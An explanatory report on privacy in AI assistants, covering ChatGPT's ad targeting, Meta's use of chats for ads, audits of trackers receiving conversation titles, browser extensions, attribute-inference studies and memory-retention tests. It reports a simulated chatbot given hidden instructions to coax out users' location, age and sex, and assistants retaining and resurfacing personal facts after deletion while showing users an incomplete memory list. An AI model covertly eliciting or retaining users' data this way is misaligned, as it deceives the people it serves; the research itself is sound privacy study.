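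A click can still reveal something about a user's conversation, because advertisers may add tracking labels to the links in their ads. Suppose the moving company writes one set of ads with the hint "relocating for a new job" and gives those links their own label. When Nora clicks one, the company learns that this visitor was probably discussing a job move, even though OpenAI has kept her conversation private. If she then orders a van, the company can attach her name to that guess. At launch, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make such guesses vaguer.

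Advertisers can also upload lists of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, up to five million at a time, which OpenAI matches to its users. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, advertisers can't see which individuals matched. If a list matches fewer than 25,000 users, the advertiser can use it only to exclude people from a campaign, such as existing customers. This prevents a company from uploading the details of 50 people and aiming an ad at them.

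OpenAI also offers a "pixel", a piece of code that an advertiser puts on its own website to report what visitors do there. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives purchases as an example of what advertisers might pass on, and showing more relevant ads as one of the uses. The help page describes the signals behind ads as information that stays within ChatGPT. That may be right about what leaves the company, but it omits the data advertisers send in. Combining a shop's record of what Nora bought with what OpenAI knows of her plans is aggregation, and OpenAI can do it without breaking its promise to keep conversations from advertisers.

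The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can also use Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets and bid for space in ChatGPT, citing three people familiar with the deals. Separately, OpenAI shares some information about its users with selected partners to advertise its own products on other companies' sites and apps.

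### Sensitive topics

OpenAI does not accept political ads. Some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet stricter criteria, but OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics.

This rule is about where an ad appears. Nora can ask about her back pain and see no ad. If she asks a week later which desk chair to buy, an ad for an orthopaedic chair would not be near a health conversation. Whether OpenAI could use the earlier chat to help choose that ad depends on which past chats it counts as signals. OpenAI says it uses "select" signals from a user's wider history, which could mean it excludes health chats, but its help page doesn't include that rule. It also promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but it could use the back pain chat to choose the ad without telling the seller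 why.

### Avoiding ads and deleting the data

A Free user who wants no ads can pay for Plus or choose the ads-free version of the Free plan, which the menu lists as "Reduce message limits". The ads-free version allows fewer messages a day and lacks some tools, such as image generation or deep research. Go subscribers can't choose it without giving up Go.

How much this option restricts someone depends on how much they use ChatGPT. A person who asks two questions a day may never notice the lower limit, but Nora, in the middle of a move, would hit it quickly. ChatGPT may then show a banner offering to upgrade her or to turn the ads back on. She may therefore be asked to reconsider refusing ads whenever she most wants another answer, while users who accept ads aren't asked to reconsider.

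Nora can also delete her ads data, meaning the record of ads she has seen and the topics OpenAI has used to choose them. OpenAI stops using it for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. Her chats remain, so unless she also turns off "Past chats and memory", the system could work out much the same topics from them again.

### The different rules in Europe

OpenAI did not offer personalised ads at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It tells advertisers to avoid customer lists there while personalised ads are unavailable. Under its European privacy policy, which also covers the United Kingdom, OpenAI will ask Free and Go users for consent to personalised ads. Those who refuse will get generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.

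OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" to show generic ads without asking for consent. This ground in European data protection law lets a company process data for its own purposes, though users may object. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI uses the same ground to measure how ads perform, and that no regulator or court has yet endorsed its reading of the law.

The split has confused some of the coverage. Cornelißen criticises reports that ChatGPT doesn't use chat histories to choose ads, because this is true only of the generic version. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a user who asks about mattresses and sees an ad based on that question, her rough location and her device. It adds that OpenAI will ask users before personalising ads. Both points fit the European policy, but an American reader could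 easily conclude, wrongly, that her past chats couldn't be used to choose ads.

The European policy also lists "User Content" among the data OpenAI may process for personalised ads, and defines it broadly to include prompts, uploaded files and data from connected services. The promise about Google apps narrows this for one set of connectors. For other connectors, a user would need to find a similar promise in the terms of the particular feature.

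### What changed between February and October

OpenAI began the test in the United States on 9 February 2026 and launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in August. Later that month it added 31 European countries. At $3 a click, the $1 billion a year that ads were bringing in by the end of August would be about 330 million clicks a year, or roughly one for every three of the billion-plus people who then used ChatGPT each week. (The real figure is uncertain, since some advertisers pay for views.)

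According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ChatGPT ads were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) gives the number of advertisers two weeks earlier as 60,000. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83 countries, but its own figures, 63 countries in September plus 26 additions, add up to 89. OpenAI's advertiser count includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, so it doesn't show how many are still buying ads.

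OpenAI has also changed its ad product. According to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), the features added in the first six months include customer lists, geographic targeting, a tracking pixel and bidding for sales. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns are now billed by the click or aimed at results such as purchases. An advertiser that pays for results has more use for data about individuals than one that pays only for views.

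Hitzig's forecast has therefore held up in part. OpenAI still describes ads as labelled, separate from answers and absent from the main subscriptions, so it has kept its most prominent promises. In other respects, its advertising has moved towards normal online practice, with more targeting and closer tracking of purchases. These changes do not contradict the launch announcement, which said that OpenAI would add formats and ways of buying ads. Only eight months have passed, whereas Facebook took years to abandon the commitments that Hitzig cites.

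### Answer independence as a promise

OpenAI's version of answer independence is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that those answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". In the hotel model, this amounts to a promise that λ is zero.

The separate ad system makes the first part more believable. ChatGPT normally cannot see the ad beneath its answer unless the user selects "Ask ChatGPT", so an advertiser would have no obvious way to change the answer. EconoTimes also gives an engineering reason for the separation: a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the reply. OpenAI would therefore have some reason to keep the systems apart even if it cared less about trust.

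But separate software cannot rule out every influence. OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers and knows which kinds of conversation earn money. It could favour answers that keep people comparing products, even if no advertiser were involved and the two systems stayed unconnected. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. Outsiders can't confirm this from documents. They could compare many answers to the same questions on plans with and without ads, although differences between the plans' models would make the results harder to interpret.

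The promise covers only ChatGPT's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business has sponsored. Nora might move from ChatGPT, which OpenAI promises will serve her, to the agent of a moving company, which has no reason to recommend a cheaper rival. OpenAI would not have broken its promise, but whether Nora noticed that it no longer applied would depend on how clearly OpenAI marked the change.

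### Meta's use of conversations elsewhere

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. It said that someone who talked to Meta AI about hiking, for example, might then see suggestions for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

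ChatGPT's contextual ads appear under the conversation that prompted them, so a user can usually see the connection. Meta's might appear days later in another app. If Nora asked Meta AI about neighbourhoods in Denver and then saw an ad for a moving company on Instagram, she might think it came from a search, a friend's post or the company's own customer list. Answer independence is hardly at issue here, because the assistant can answer her honestly and still supply the data for the ad.

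Meta said that it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. It goes further than OpenAI in limiting which conversations can be used, since OpenAI's stated rule is about where ads appear. If both companies followed their rules exactly, Nora's question about back pain could not lead to a chair ad on Instagram, but OpenAI's rule leaves the equivalent case open. Meta's rule depends on software that can recognise a health conversation, though, and the software might classify a question about desk chairs for someone who can't sit for long as shopping.

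Meta gave users less choice in other respects. They could adjust their general ad preferences, but Meta offered no setting to exclude their AI conversations from ad selection. It did not initially use conversations this way in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. At both companies, a user's protection therefore depends heavily on where she lives.

### Other operators

Google's promise about Gemini chats doesn't cover AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, where it has placed ads since 2024. Different rules therefore apply to the same question depending on whether someone asks it in the Gemini app or in the search box.

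Microsoft put ads into its chatbot, now called Copilot, in 2023. In 2024 it announced that it would train its models on consumers' Copilot conversations unless they opted out. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and had backed away from advertising by early 2026. Its reversal is some evidence that reputation restrains operators, although a small company with paying subscribers gives up far less by refusing ads than Google would.

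Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in February 2026, days before OpenAI's test began, that Claude would remain free of ads, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Anthropic can still train on consumers' chats if they allow it. In 2025 it started asking for this permission, with the option already switched on in the form, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. Apple has said that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions.

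Users comparing these companies have to check their advertising and training policies separately. Claude has no ads, for example, but its operator may train AI models on a user's chats unless she changes the setting.

### What the policies disclose and what users know

In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University analyzed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using a list of questions based on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The companies often left out information that a reader would need.

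These findings describe what companies "appeared" to do because the researchers could code only what the companies had written. A company with a vague policy may be cautious or careless in practice. The study also predates ads in ChatGPT, so it is better evidence on training than on advertising.

Defaults have more effect when people don't know about them. Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert surveyed 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in 2024, mainly to measure how often people use chatbots in risky ways. About a third used one at least weekly. Most of those regular users did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. Half said they removed sensitive details from what they entered, and a few had entered information as sensitive as passwords. People tend to understate careless behaviour in surveys, so the true share who take precautions is probably lower. The results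 suggest that an opt-out mostly protects people who have already heard of it. OpenAI's ad personalisation setting works the same way for American users.

Evidence about how people feel is harder to interpret because much of it comes from companies that stand to gain from the results. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had caused "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it did not explain in that announcement how it measured trust. A May 2026 Harris Poll of 2,066 American adults, commissioned by an ad-blocking company, found that 72% had concerns. Both results can be true, because a person can be concerned and still use ChatGPT as before.

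People's behaviour often doesn't match their concerns in this way, and continued use doesn't prove consent either. Nora might dislike the ads but stay because ChatGPT already has the whole history of her move. The share of Free users who accept fewer messages to get rid of ads would be better evidence, since those users give something up. But that share would also depend on how many people had found the setting.

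## Network measurements of where conversation data goes

OpenAI says that advertisers never receive users' chats. Outsiders can partly check such claims because much of the data an assistant shares with other companies leaves directly from the user's browser or phone, where researchers can record it.

### How researchers record the traffic

Researchers open an account under a test identity, using a clean browser or phone. They hold a scripted conversation, record every request the device sends, and search the recordings for the words they typed, the test email address, and the conversation's title and link. Companies often encode or compress such data, so Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, searched for each item in about twenty altered forms as well as in plain text. Researchers then identify who owns each web domain that received matching data. For example,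 data sent to doubleclick.net goes to Google.

Most of the recipients run *trackers*. A tracker is code from another company that a website or app includes to count visits, measure advertising or detect faults. The code sends data back to that company, which can recognise the same person on different days by a *persistent identifier*, such as a browser cookie, an Android phone's advertising ID or a hashed email address. Hashing turns an address into a code that looks random, but the same address always produces the same code, so a company that already knows Nora's address can compute the code and recognise her.

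A *conversation permalink* is the fixed web address of one conversation. If the operator lets only its owner open it, the link shows a tracker only which conversation the owner visited. Otherwise, anyone with the link can read the whole conversation.

### Why trackers receive chat titles

Many of these disclosures seem to be accidental. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, used a modified browser that logs what each script on a page reads before the script sends anything. Trackers built for ordinary websites collect the page title, which on a shop's site might be "Men's Running Shoes". Assistants give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes the user's question. If Nora asks how to resign after her bonus, the title might be "Resigning after the March bonus", and a tracker will collect it.

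Working from the eastern United States in May 2026, Bekos and colleagues audited the websites of 42 chatbots, accepting all cookies. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. They then traced nine of the general-purpose chatbots in more detail. All nine disclosed the title when the user returned to an earlier chat, and six disclosed the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so every advertising tag that collected the address also received the prompt.

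Session-replay tools record what appears on a page, not just its title, so that the page's owner can study how visitors use it. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft's replay tool, Clarity. All three chatbots' privacy policies name some data recipients but leave out Clarity. Of the 20 chatbots, 17 contacted at least one outside company and 15 disclosed a conversation's link or identifier.

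Some of the most sensitive disclosures came from specialised services. Bekos and colleagues included 17 chatbots for education, health or law in their tests, and five of them sent exact prompts to trackers. Health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and poor sleep, and legal chatbots passed on a question about immigration status.

Trackers could often identify the user whose data they received. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that disclosed conversation titles or prompts to trackers, 11 also sent a tracker the user's email address, and for eight of those 11, a single company received both. In six of those eight cases, the email address and the conversation data arrived in the same request or shared an identifier. Google received more than 40% of all tracker requests from the general-purpose chatbots. Someone who uses a different assistant for each part of her life may therefore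 still be giving one company information about every part.

### What nine leading assistants disclosed

The most detailed study of the best-known assistants is *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, a team based mainly at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They tested nine services on the web and eight of them as Android apps. Rijo (2026) describes the design in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The team worked in Spain in May 2026 and wrote prompts as a person asking about a medical condition would. They ignored, rejected or accepted cookies, used guest, free and paid accounts, and tested shared and unshared conversations. They analysed each combination once, because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

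All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. Of the 44 outside organisations contacted, 34 were in advertising or tracking. Firebase, a set of Google tools for app developers, was in all eight Android apps. Contact alone does not mean a company received anything about a conversation, but six of the nine web versions and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

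The table lists the disclosures by service, based on accounts of the study in MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026), and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*.

| Service | Data disclosed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Conversation link and title | Google, Meta, TikTok, X |
| Grok, shared pages | Also the latest prompt; an image of the chat | Meta and TikTok; TikTok |
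| Perplexity | Conversation link and email address | Datadog |
| Perplexity, Android app | Text typed by users without an account | Wingify |
| Claude | Conversation link and email address; conversation identifier | Intercom; Datadog |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | Conversation link, title and email address | Intercom |
| ChatGPT | Conversation identifier | Datadog |
| Gemini | Conversation title | A tracking service, probably Google's own |

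The web versions of DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI disclosed no conversation data in this study. ChatGPT and Claude sent Datadog a conversation identifier, which is enough to reconstruct the link.

Datadog monitors software for faults, Intercom supplies customer-support chat windows, and Wingify lets companies compare versions of a product. None of them is an advertising network, and an operator may have ordinary reasons to use them. But Intercom doesn't need to know which conversation Nora has open unless she asks for support. Grok's disclosures are more serious because Meta and TikTok, which sell targeted advertising, received the conversation's title along with cookies that identify the user. For a question about the first signs of Parkinson's disease, Grok's title was "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms".

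Other audits differ on some of these services, especially ChatGPT. LeakyLM, the IMDEA team's first report, from May 2026, described ChatGPT sending titles and links to Google Analytics from free accounts. Bekos and colleagues, working from the United States that month, saw titles go to Meta. The later IMDEA paper reports only the identifier sent to Datadog. An operator can change its trackers from week to week or use different ones by country and account type, and each audit sampled only a few sessions. The recorded disclosures did happen, but finding none in a session doesn't show that a service never shares data.

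### Rejecting cookies, paying and private chats

Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services were still active after the IMDEA team rejected non-essential cookies. That would match 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services the team found on the web. The figure counts services that still ran and doesn't measure how much rejecting cookies reduced leaks of conversations. Cornelißen reports that trackers at four of the nine assistants kept collecting data after a refusal.

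The effect on conversation data depended on the operator:

- On Grok's website, rejecting cookies stopped the disclosures from a user's own chats. LeakyLM had earlier found that Google Analytics still received Grok's titles and links whatever the user chose, so either Grok changed or the two tests caught different conditions.
- On Claude, it stopped the data going to Datadog and to advertising platforms. Intercom still received the link and the email address, because Anthropic classes Intercom's cookies as necessary.
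- On Perplexity, Datadog received the link and the email address either way.
- Le Chat did not offer a way to refuse.

The Android apps did not show cookie banners at all. Users turned everything on by accepting the terms of service.

Paying for a subscription made no clear difference to tracking. Nora's Plus subscription keeps ads out of ChatGPT, but the study offers no evidence that it also keeps trackers out. The study excluded business plans, so its results do not cover a company's official accounts.

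Private or temporary chats may protect users better. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the seven chatbots that offered such a mode, no outside company received the prompt, the link or the user's identity. But according to LeakyLM's warning to users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, their data had gone to trackers whether or not they used a private or incognito mode. The two accounts may refer to different modes, since a private browser window is not the same as an assistant's temporary chat. Jazlan and colleagues also started recording only after the private chat began, so their result doesn't cover what a site collects beforehand in normal mode.

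### Shared links

All nine assistants let people share a conversation through a link that works without a login. Nine outside companies had code on these pages and could see the full conversation. When Nora sends her sister a link to a Grok chat, the sister decides whether to accept cookies. If she does, Meta and TikTok receive the chat's title and Nora's latest question, and TikTok also receives a preview image of the chat. In the IMDEA team's published example, the image shows a question about a biopsy result.

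Grok also made ordinary conversation links public by default, even if the user had never shared them. LeakyLM found that account holders could restrict access but guests could not. Perplexity made guests' conversations public too, while ChatGPT and Claude let only the owner open a conversation unless they shared it. A leaked Grok link is therefore much more revealing than a leaked ChatGPT link.

To find out whether anyone was reading Grok's conversations, the researchers planted test links in some of them. Over the following hours and days, the links were opened from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. Something had therefore read the text, but it may have been the systems of xAI, which runs Grok and also holds the conversations. Perplexity, for example, repeatedly fetched links planted in its own conversations, even when the prompt told it not to. The researchers stress that they have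 no evidence that any tracker read a conversation.

People may also share more than they realise. In the longer shared conversations that *Chatbot Confessions* examines, 60% of the private information appears in the last quarter. Users may become less careful as a conversation goes on, or the assistant may need more personal details by then. A user who shares a long chat for its opening question may have forgotten what she wrote near the end.

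### Assistants that read the open page

A browser extension can access far more than a chatbot's website can. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited ten extensions that add an AI assistant to Google's Chrome browser. The most popular had 4 million installations. The team ran all traffic through an interception proxy, a program that decrypts traffic between the laptop and the internet. With each extension, they visited ten public websites, such as news sites and shops, and ten private ones, such as a health portal, an email account and a bank. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it.

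Nine of the ten extensions sent the user's question to their operators' servers instead of directly to the model's provider. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, including medical records and private messages, although its Chrome store listing said "we do not collect or sell userdata". Only Merlin copied what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's refund page.

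Some of this collection was necessary, because the researchers had asked for summaries and an assistant needs the text of a page to summarise it. Collecting the contents of a form or sending data to trackers is harder to justify. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, while MaxAI and Harpa sent the address of the open page to Mixpanel, an analytics company.

Two of the extensions offered much the same service with less access. Perplexity's sent the page's address instead of its contents. Perplexity's server then fetched the page, so it could read a news article but not a health record behind a login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site. These results describe the extensions as of early 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

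### How companies and regulators responded

Perplexity made the quickest change. On 31 March 2026, a user filed a class action in the United States over its use of trackers, and by 3 April it had stopped sending conversation links to Meta. LeakyLM says the likely cause was the lawsuit, not the paper's own disclosures.

The IMDEA team reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the United Kingdom on 13 April and to xAI on 17 April. In May, Spain's data protection authority cited the research and asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, to discuss the issue at its June meeting. The team's September paper does not report an outcome. OpenAI added a passage about outside trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, though the researchers don't claim to have caused it. According to Cornelißen, xAI had not replied by September,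 and Grok's links were still public on 10 September.

ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had seen collecting conversation titles, so the table above, which describes May 2026, is partly out of date. The researchers also notified the operators of the other chatbots involved. TheLawGPT, a legal assistant, fixed its tracker's settings. Four companies passed the report to the relevant teams, and two only confirmed receipt.

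Many disclosures appear easy to stop. Jazlan and colleagues recommend that sites give chat pages neutral titles, hide conversation links from analytics tools, and mask text in session recordings. Operators can do all of this without giving up analytics.

### What the recordings miss

Suppose Nora, back on the Free plan, asks ChatGPT how to pack a kitchen. A recording of her network traffic shows her question going to OpenAI and an answer coming back with an ad beneath it. OpenAI chooses the ad on its own servers, so the recording looks the same whether OpenAI used only that question or also two years of her chats. Network measurements can therefore test claims about third-party sharing but provide almost no evidence about first-party use.

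Counting third-party contacts can make the companies with the largest advertising businesses look as if they share the least data. Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties, but Google and Meta own the services that these assistants contacted instead. Meta has said that it uses conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram, which a recording of Meta AI's traffic would not show. The results also depend on how a study defines a third party. Jazlan and colleagues treated Google Analytics as part of Gemini's own operation, while the IMDEA team counted Google's analytics and advertising services as third parties even when Google ran the assistant. Sending a Gemini title to Google Analytics is therefore a disclosure only under the IMDEA team's definition.

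Operators can also pass data on from their own servers, where recording the browser's traffic cannot reveal the transfer and an ad blocker cannot stop it. When a Claude user accepts all cookies, her browser reports her activity to a domain that belongs to Anthropic. The IMDEA team found a settings file that told Anthropic's servers to forward these events to 11 outside platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. According to LeakyLM, the settings for Facebook allowed the user's email address but blocked conversation titles. The researchers inferred the forwarding from the file and did not observe it, so their method would not work on an operator that kept its settings private.

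A traffic recording also cannot show what happens to data after it arrives, such as whether Datadog deletes a conversation link after a week or whether Meta adds a conversation's title to someone's advertising profile. The counts of assistants that share data are therefore minimums, and they do not measure how much harm the sharing did.

To learn what an operator does with data internally, researchers have to look for its effects, for example by giving an assistant a fact and checking whether its later behaviour changes. Vekaria and colleagues also did this, and four of the ten browser assistants they tested could still answer questions about the user's age, income and interests in a new tab.

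## Experiments on what an assistant can infer and carry over

Nora has told her assistant when she plans to resign, but not her age or how she votes. If the assistant passes her plan on to someone else, that is disclosure. It could also work out her age from the things she asks about. This is *inference*, because the assistant arrives at a fact she never stated. Removing her name and date of birth from the record protects her fairly well against disclosure but less well against inference.

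### Guessing from writing

Language models could already make such inferences in 2023. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each writer, such as sex, location and income. The researchers made the answer key by reading the same comments and recording their own conclusions, which took about 112 hours. They could search the web and see which forum a comment came from, while the models saw only the text.

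GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched the answer key on its first guess 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on income (63%, based on only 40 examples). The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

GPT-4 can infer a writer's location from small details. In one illustration, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work but names no city. GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool helped most where writers had stated a fact outright, and much less where a reader had to reason from hints.

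The 85.5% covers only facts that the researchers could work out with reasonable confidence themselves, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160, or about a quarter. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves. GPT-4 nearly matched careful human readers where the text contained a clue, which is far from knowing 85% of the facts about a stranger. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the data in such tests are clean and chosen to contain personal information, whereas real activity is noisy and much of it reveals nothing.

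An assistant has an advantage over someone reading old forum posts because it can ask questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly companion chatbot with hidden instructions to find out each user's home location, age and sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot got 59% of them right. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the result shows that such a chatbot is feasible but not how guarded real people would be.

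### Real chat histories

Later work automated the profiling further and moved from forum posts to conversations with assistants. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that a manual check of 1,000 inferences such agents had made about Reddit users found accuracy between 85% and 100%. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 facts from a single conversation, though that was the most extreme case. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who have inferred facts from images and personality traits from chats, and have found that leaks accumulate over repeated conversations.

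The most informative evidence about ordinary users comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), a study of the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. About a third of the messages in the full collection contained personal information. The researchers discarded messages that stated a demographic fact outright and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer those facts from the rest.

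They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age band. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. In at least half of the cases where the model settled on the right country or gender, it needed no more than the first 5% of the person's messages. The researchers do not make clear whether they also removed place names, which would have made the country easier to guess if left in.

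The errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, the model took technical questions as a sign of being male or Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and current interests as a sign of youth. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, correctly identified the country of only about half of the Pakistani users, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age band. If Nora is 52 and asks about new software, an operator using a similar model might treat her as 30. Her real age would stay private, but she would receive whatever the operator thinks suits a 30-year-old.

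For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT histories with Google searches and YouTube activity. ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses about age, education and voting, and searches the best about gender, religion and income. Voting was hard to infer from any source, with a best score of 0.52, and income reached only 0.62. A company that holds both chat and search records, as Google does, could presumably infer more by combining them, but the researchers did not test a model on the combined records.

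### What a phone adds

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app called PRIVA-SEE to find out what a company could learn from the permissions people routinely grant. They paid 465 American phone owners $15 each to install it and give it access to their photos, calendar, location and contacts. The app uploaded the phone's current location and up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, 5,000 contacts and ten photos. It chose photos that were likely to be sensitive, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private".

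Two open models then looked for facts about the owner's health, politics, relationships and habits. A final step picked the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, and the owner rated each one. Owners called 48.8% of the guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

Radway and colleagues report accuracy by the source that the model cited, not by the type of fact:

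| Source cited | Guesses rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Area codes of contacts | 62.3% |
| Calendar and reminders | 59.3% |
| Contacts | 53.9% |
| Screenshots | 52.9% |

They report only how common each type of fact was among the guesses. About 25% of the guesses concerned location, 17% finances, 11% relationships, 10% employment and 8.5% medical conditions. The model seems to have been weak on finances, since the most common reason owners gave for an error was a wrong assumption about income. It often assumed that a person was as wealthy as their neighbourhood. The sample had a larger share of people on low incomes than the country as a whole, which would have made this mistake more frequent.

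Some of the correct guesses were intimate. A calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" led the model to conclude that the owner was taking medication for ADHD, and a relative's ultrasound appointment led it to conclude that the relative was pregnant. The relative had not installed the app or agreed to anything. Nora's sister, who writes to her about their mother's health, is in the same position.

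The ratings probably overstate the system's accuracy in one respect, because about 24% of the guesses concerned "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right than a claim about one person. The researchers compare their result with a finding that data brokers, companies that trade in personal profiles, got people's gender and age band right only 24.4% of the time. That comparison favours PRIVA-SEE, which could choose its five best guesses on any subject, while the brokers had to answer a set question. In another respect, the result understates what is possible, because the models were open ones not adapted for advertising and they saw only ten photos.

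The researchers don't report a dollar cost. Generating the guesses took an average of 2.73 minutes per person on a cluster of eight NVIDIA H200 chips. If one person's data occupied all eight chips throughout, and each chip rented for an assumed $3 an hour, the cost would be about $1.10 per person. An operator would need only a modest reason to spend that on every free user.

PRIVA-SEE provides less evidence about aggregation than its range of sources suggests. The models analysed each type of data separately before the final step chose among the results, and the study did not compare guesses from one source with guesses from all of them. The models' errors suggest that combining sources would improve the guesses. A model that guesses Nora's income from her postcode may be wrong, but an operator with access to her payment accounts can correct the guess. Her accounts could also show whether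 a weekly clinic visit is for her or her mother.

Owners were at least somewhat comfortable with 66% of the guesses they rated accurate, compared with 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. But after seeing what a model could do with the permissions it had, they were less willing to grant them to apps, especially access to photos.

### What assistants keep after deletion

PRIVA-SEE was a research system, but *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what commercial assistants retain. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, using free accounts in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal facts each, covering identity, health, money, family, location and harmful habits. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer would more likely come from the account than from a lucky guess.

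The researchers planted the facts in ordinary conversations, such as requests for help with a task, without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history but kept the assistant's memory, and asked about each fact. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. Replika's figures in the second and fourth columns below are calculated from the averages Jarin and colleagues give for all five products.

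| Assistant | Facts kept after deleting chats | Facts shown on the memory page | Correct answers to direct questions, memory kept | Correct answers, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% |

The columns measure different things. A fact counted as kept if it appeared even once on the memory page or in an answer, while the last two columns give the share of all answers that were correct. Even so, ChatGPT kept about twice as many facts as it showed the user. That fits OpenAI's warning that its memory summary can leave things out. A user who relies on the summary to decide what to delete is working from an incomplete list.

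In this test, deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude, about halfway for Replika, and poorly for ChatGPT and Copilot. After full deletion, ChatGPT still produced details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a work-visa approval and an estrangement from parents. Those are hard to guess, though other facts, such as relationship status, are easier. The test doesn't show why the facts survived. The companies may delete slowly, in which case 48 hours was too short a wait, or they may keep copies that the delete button doesn't remove.

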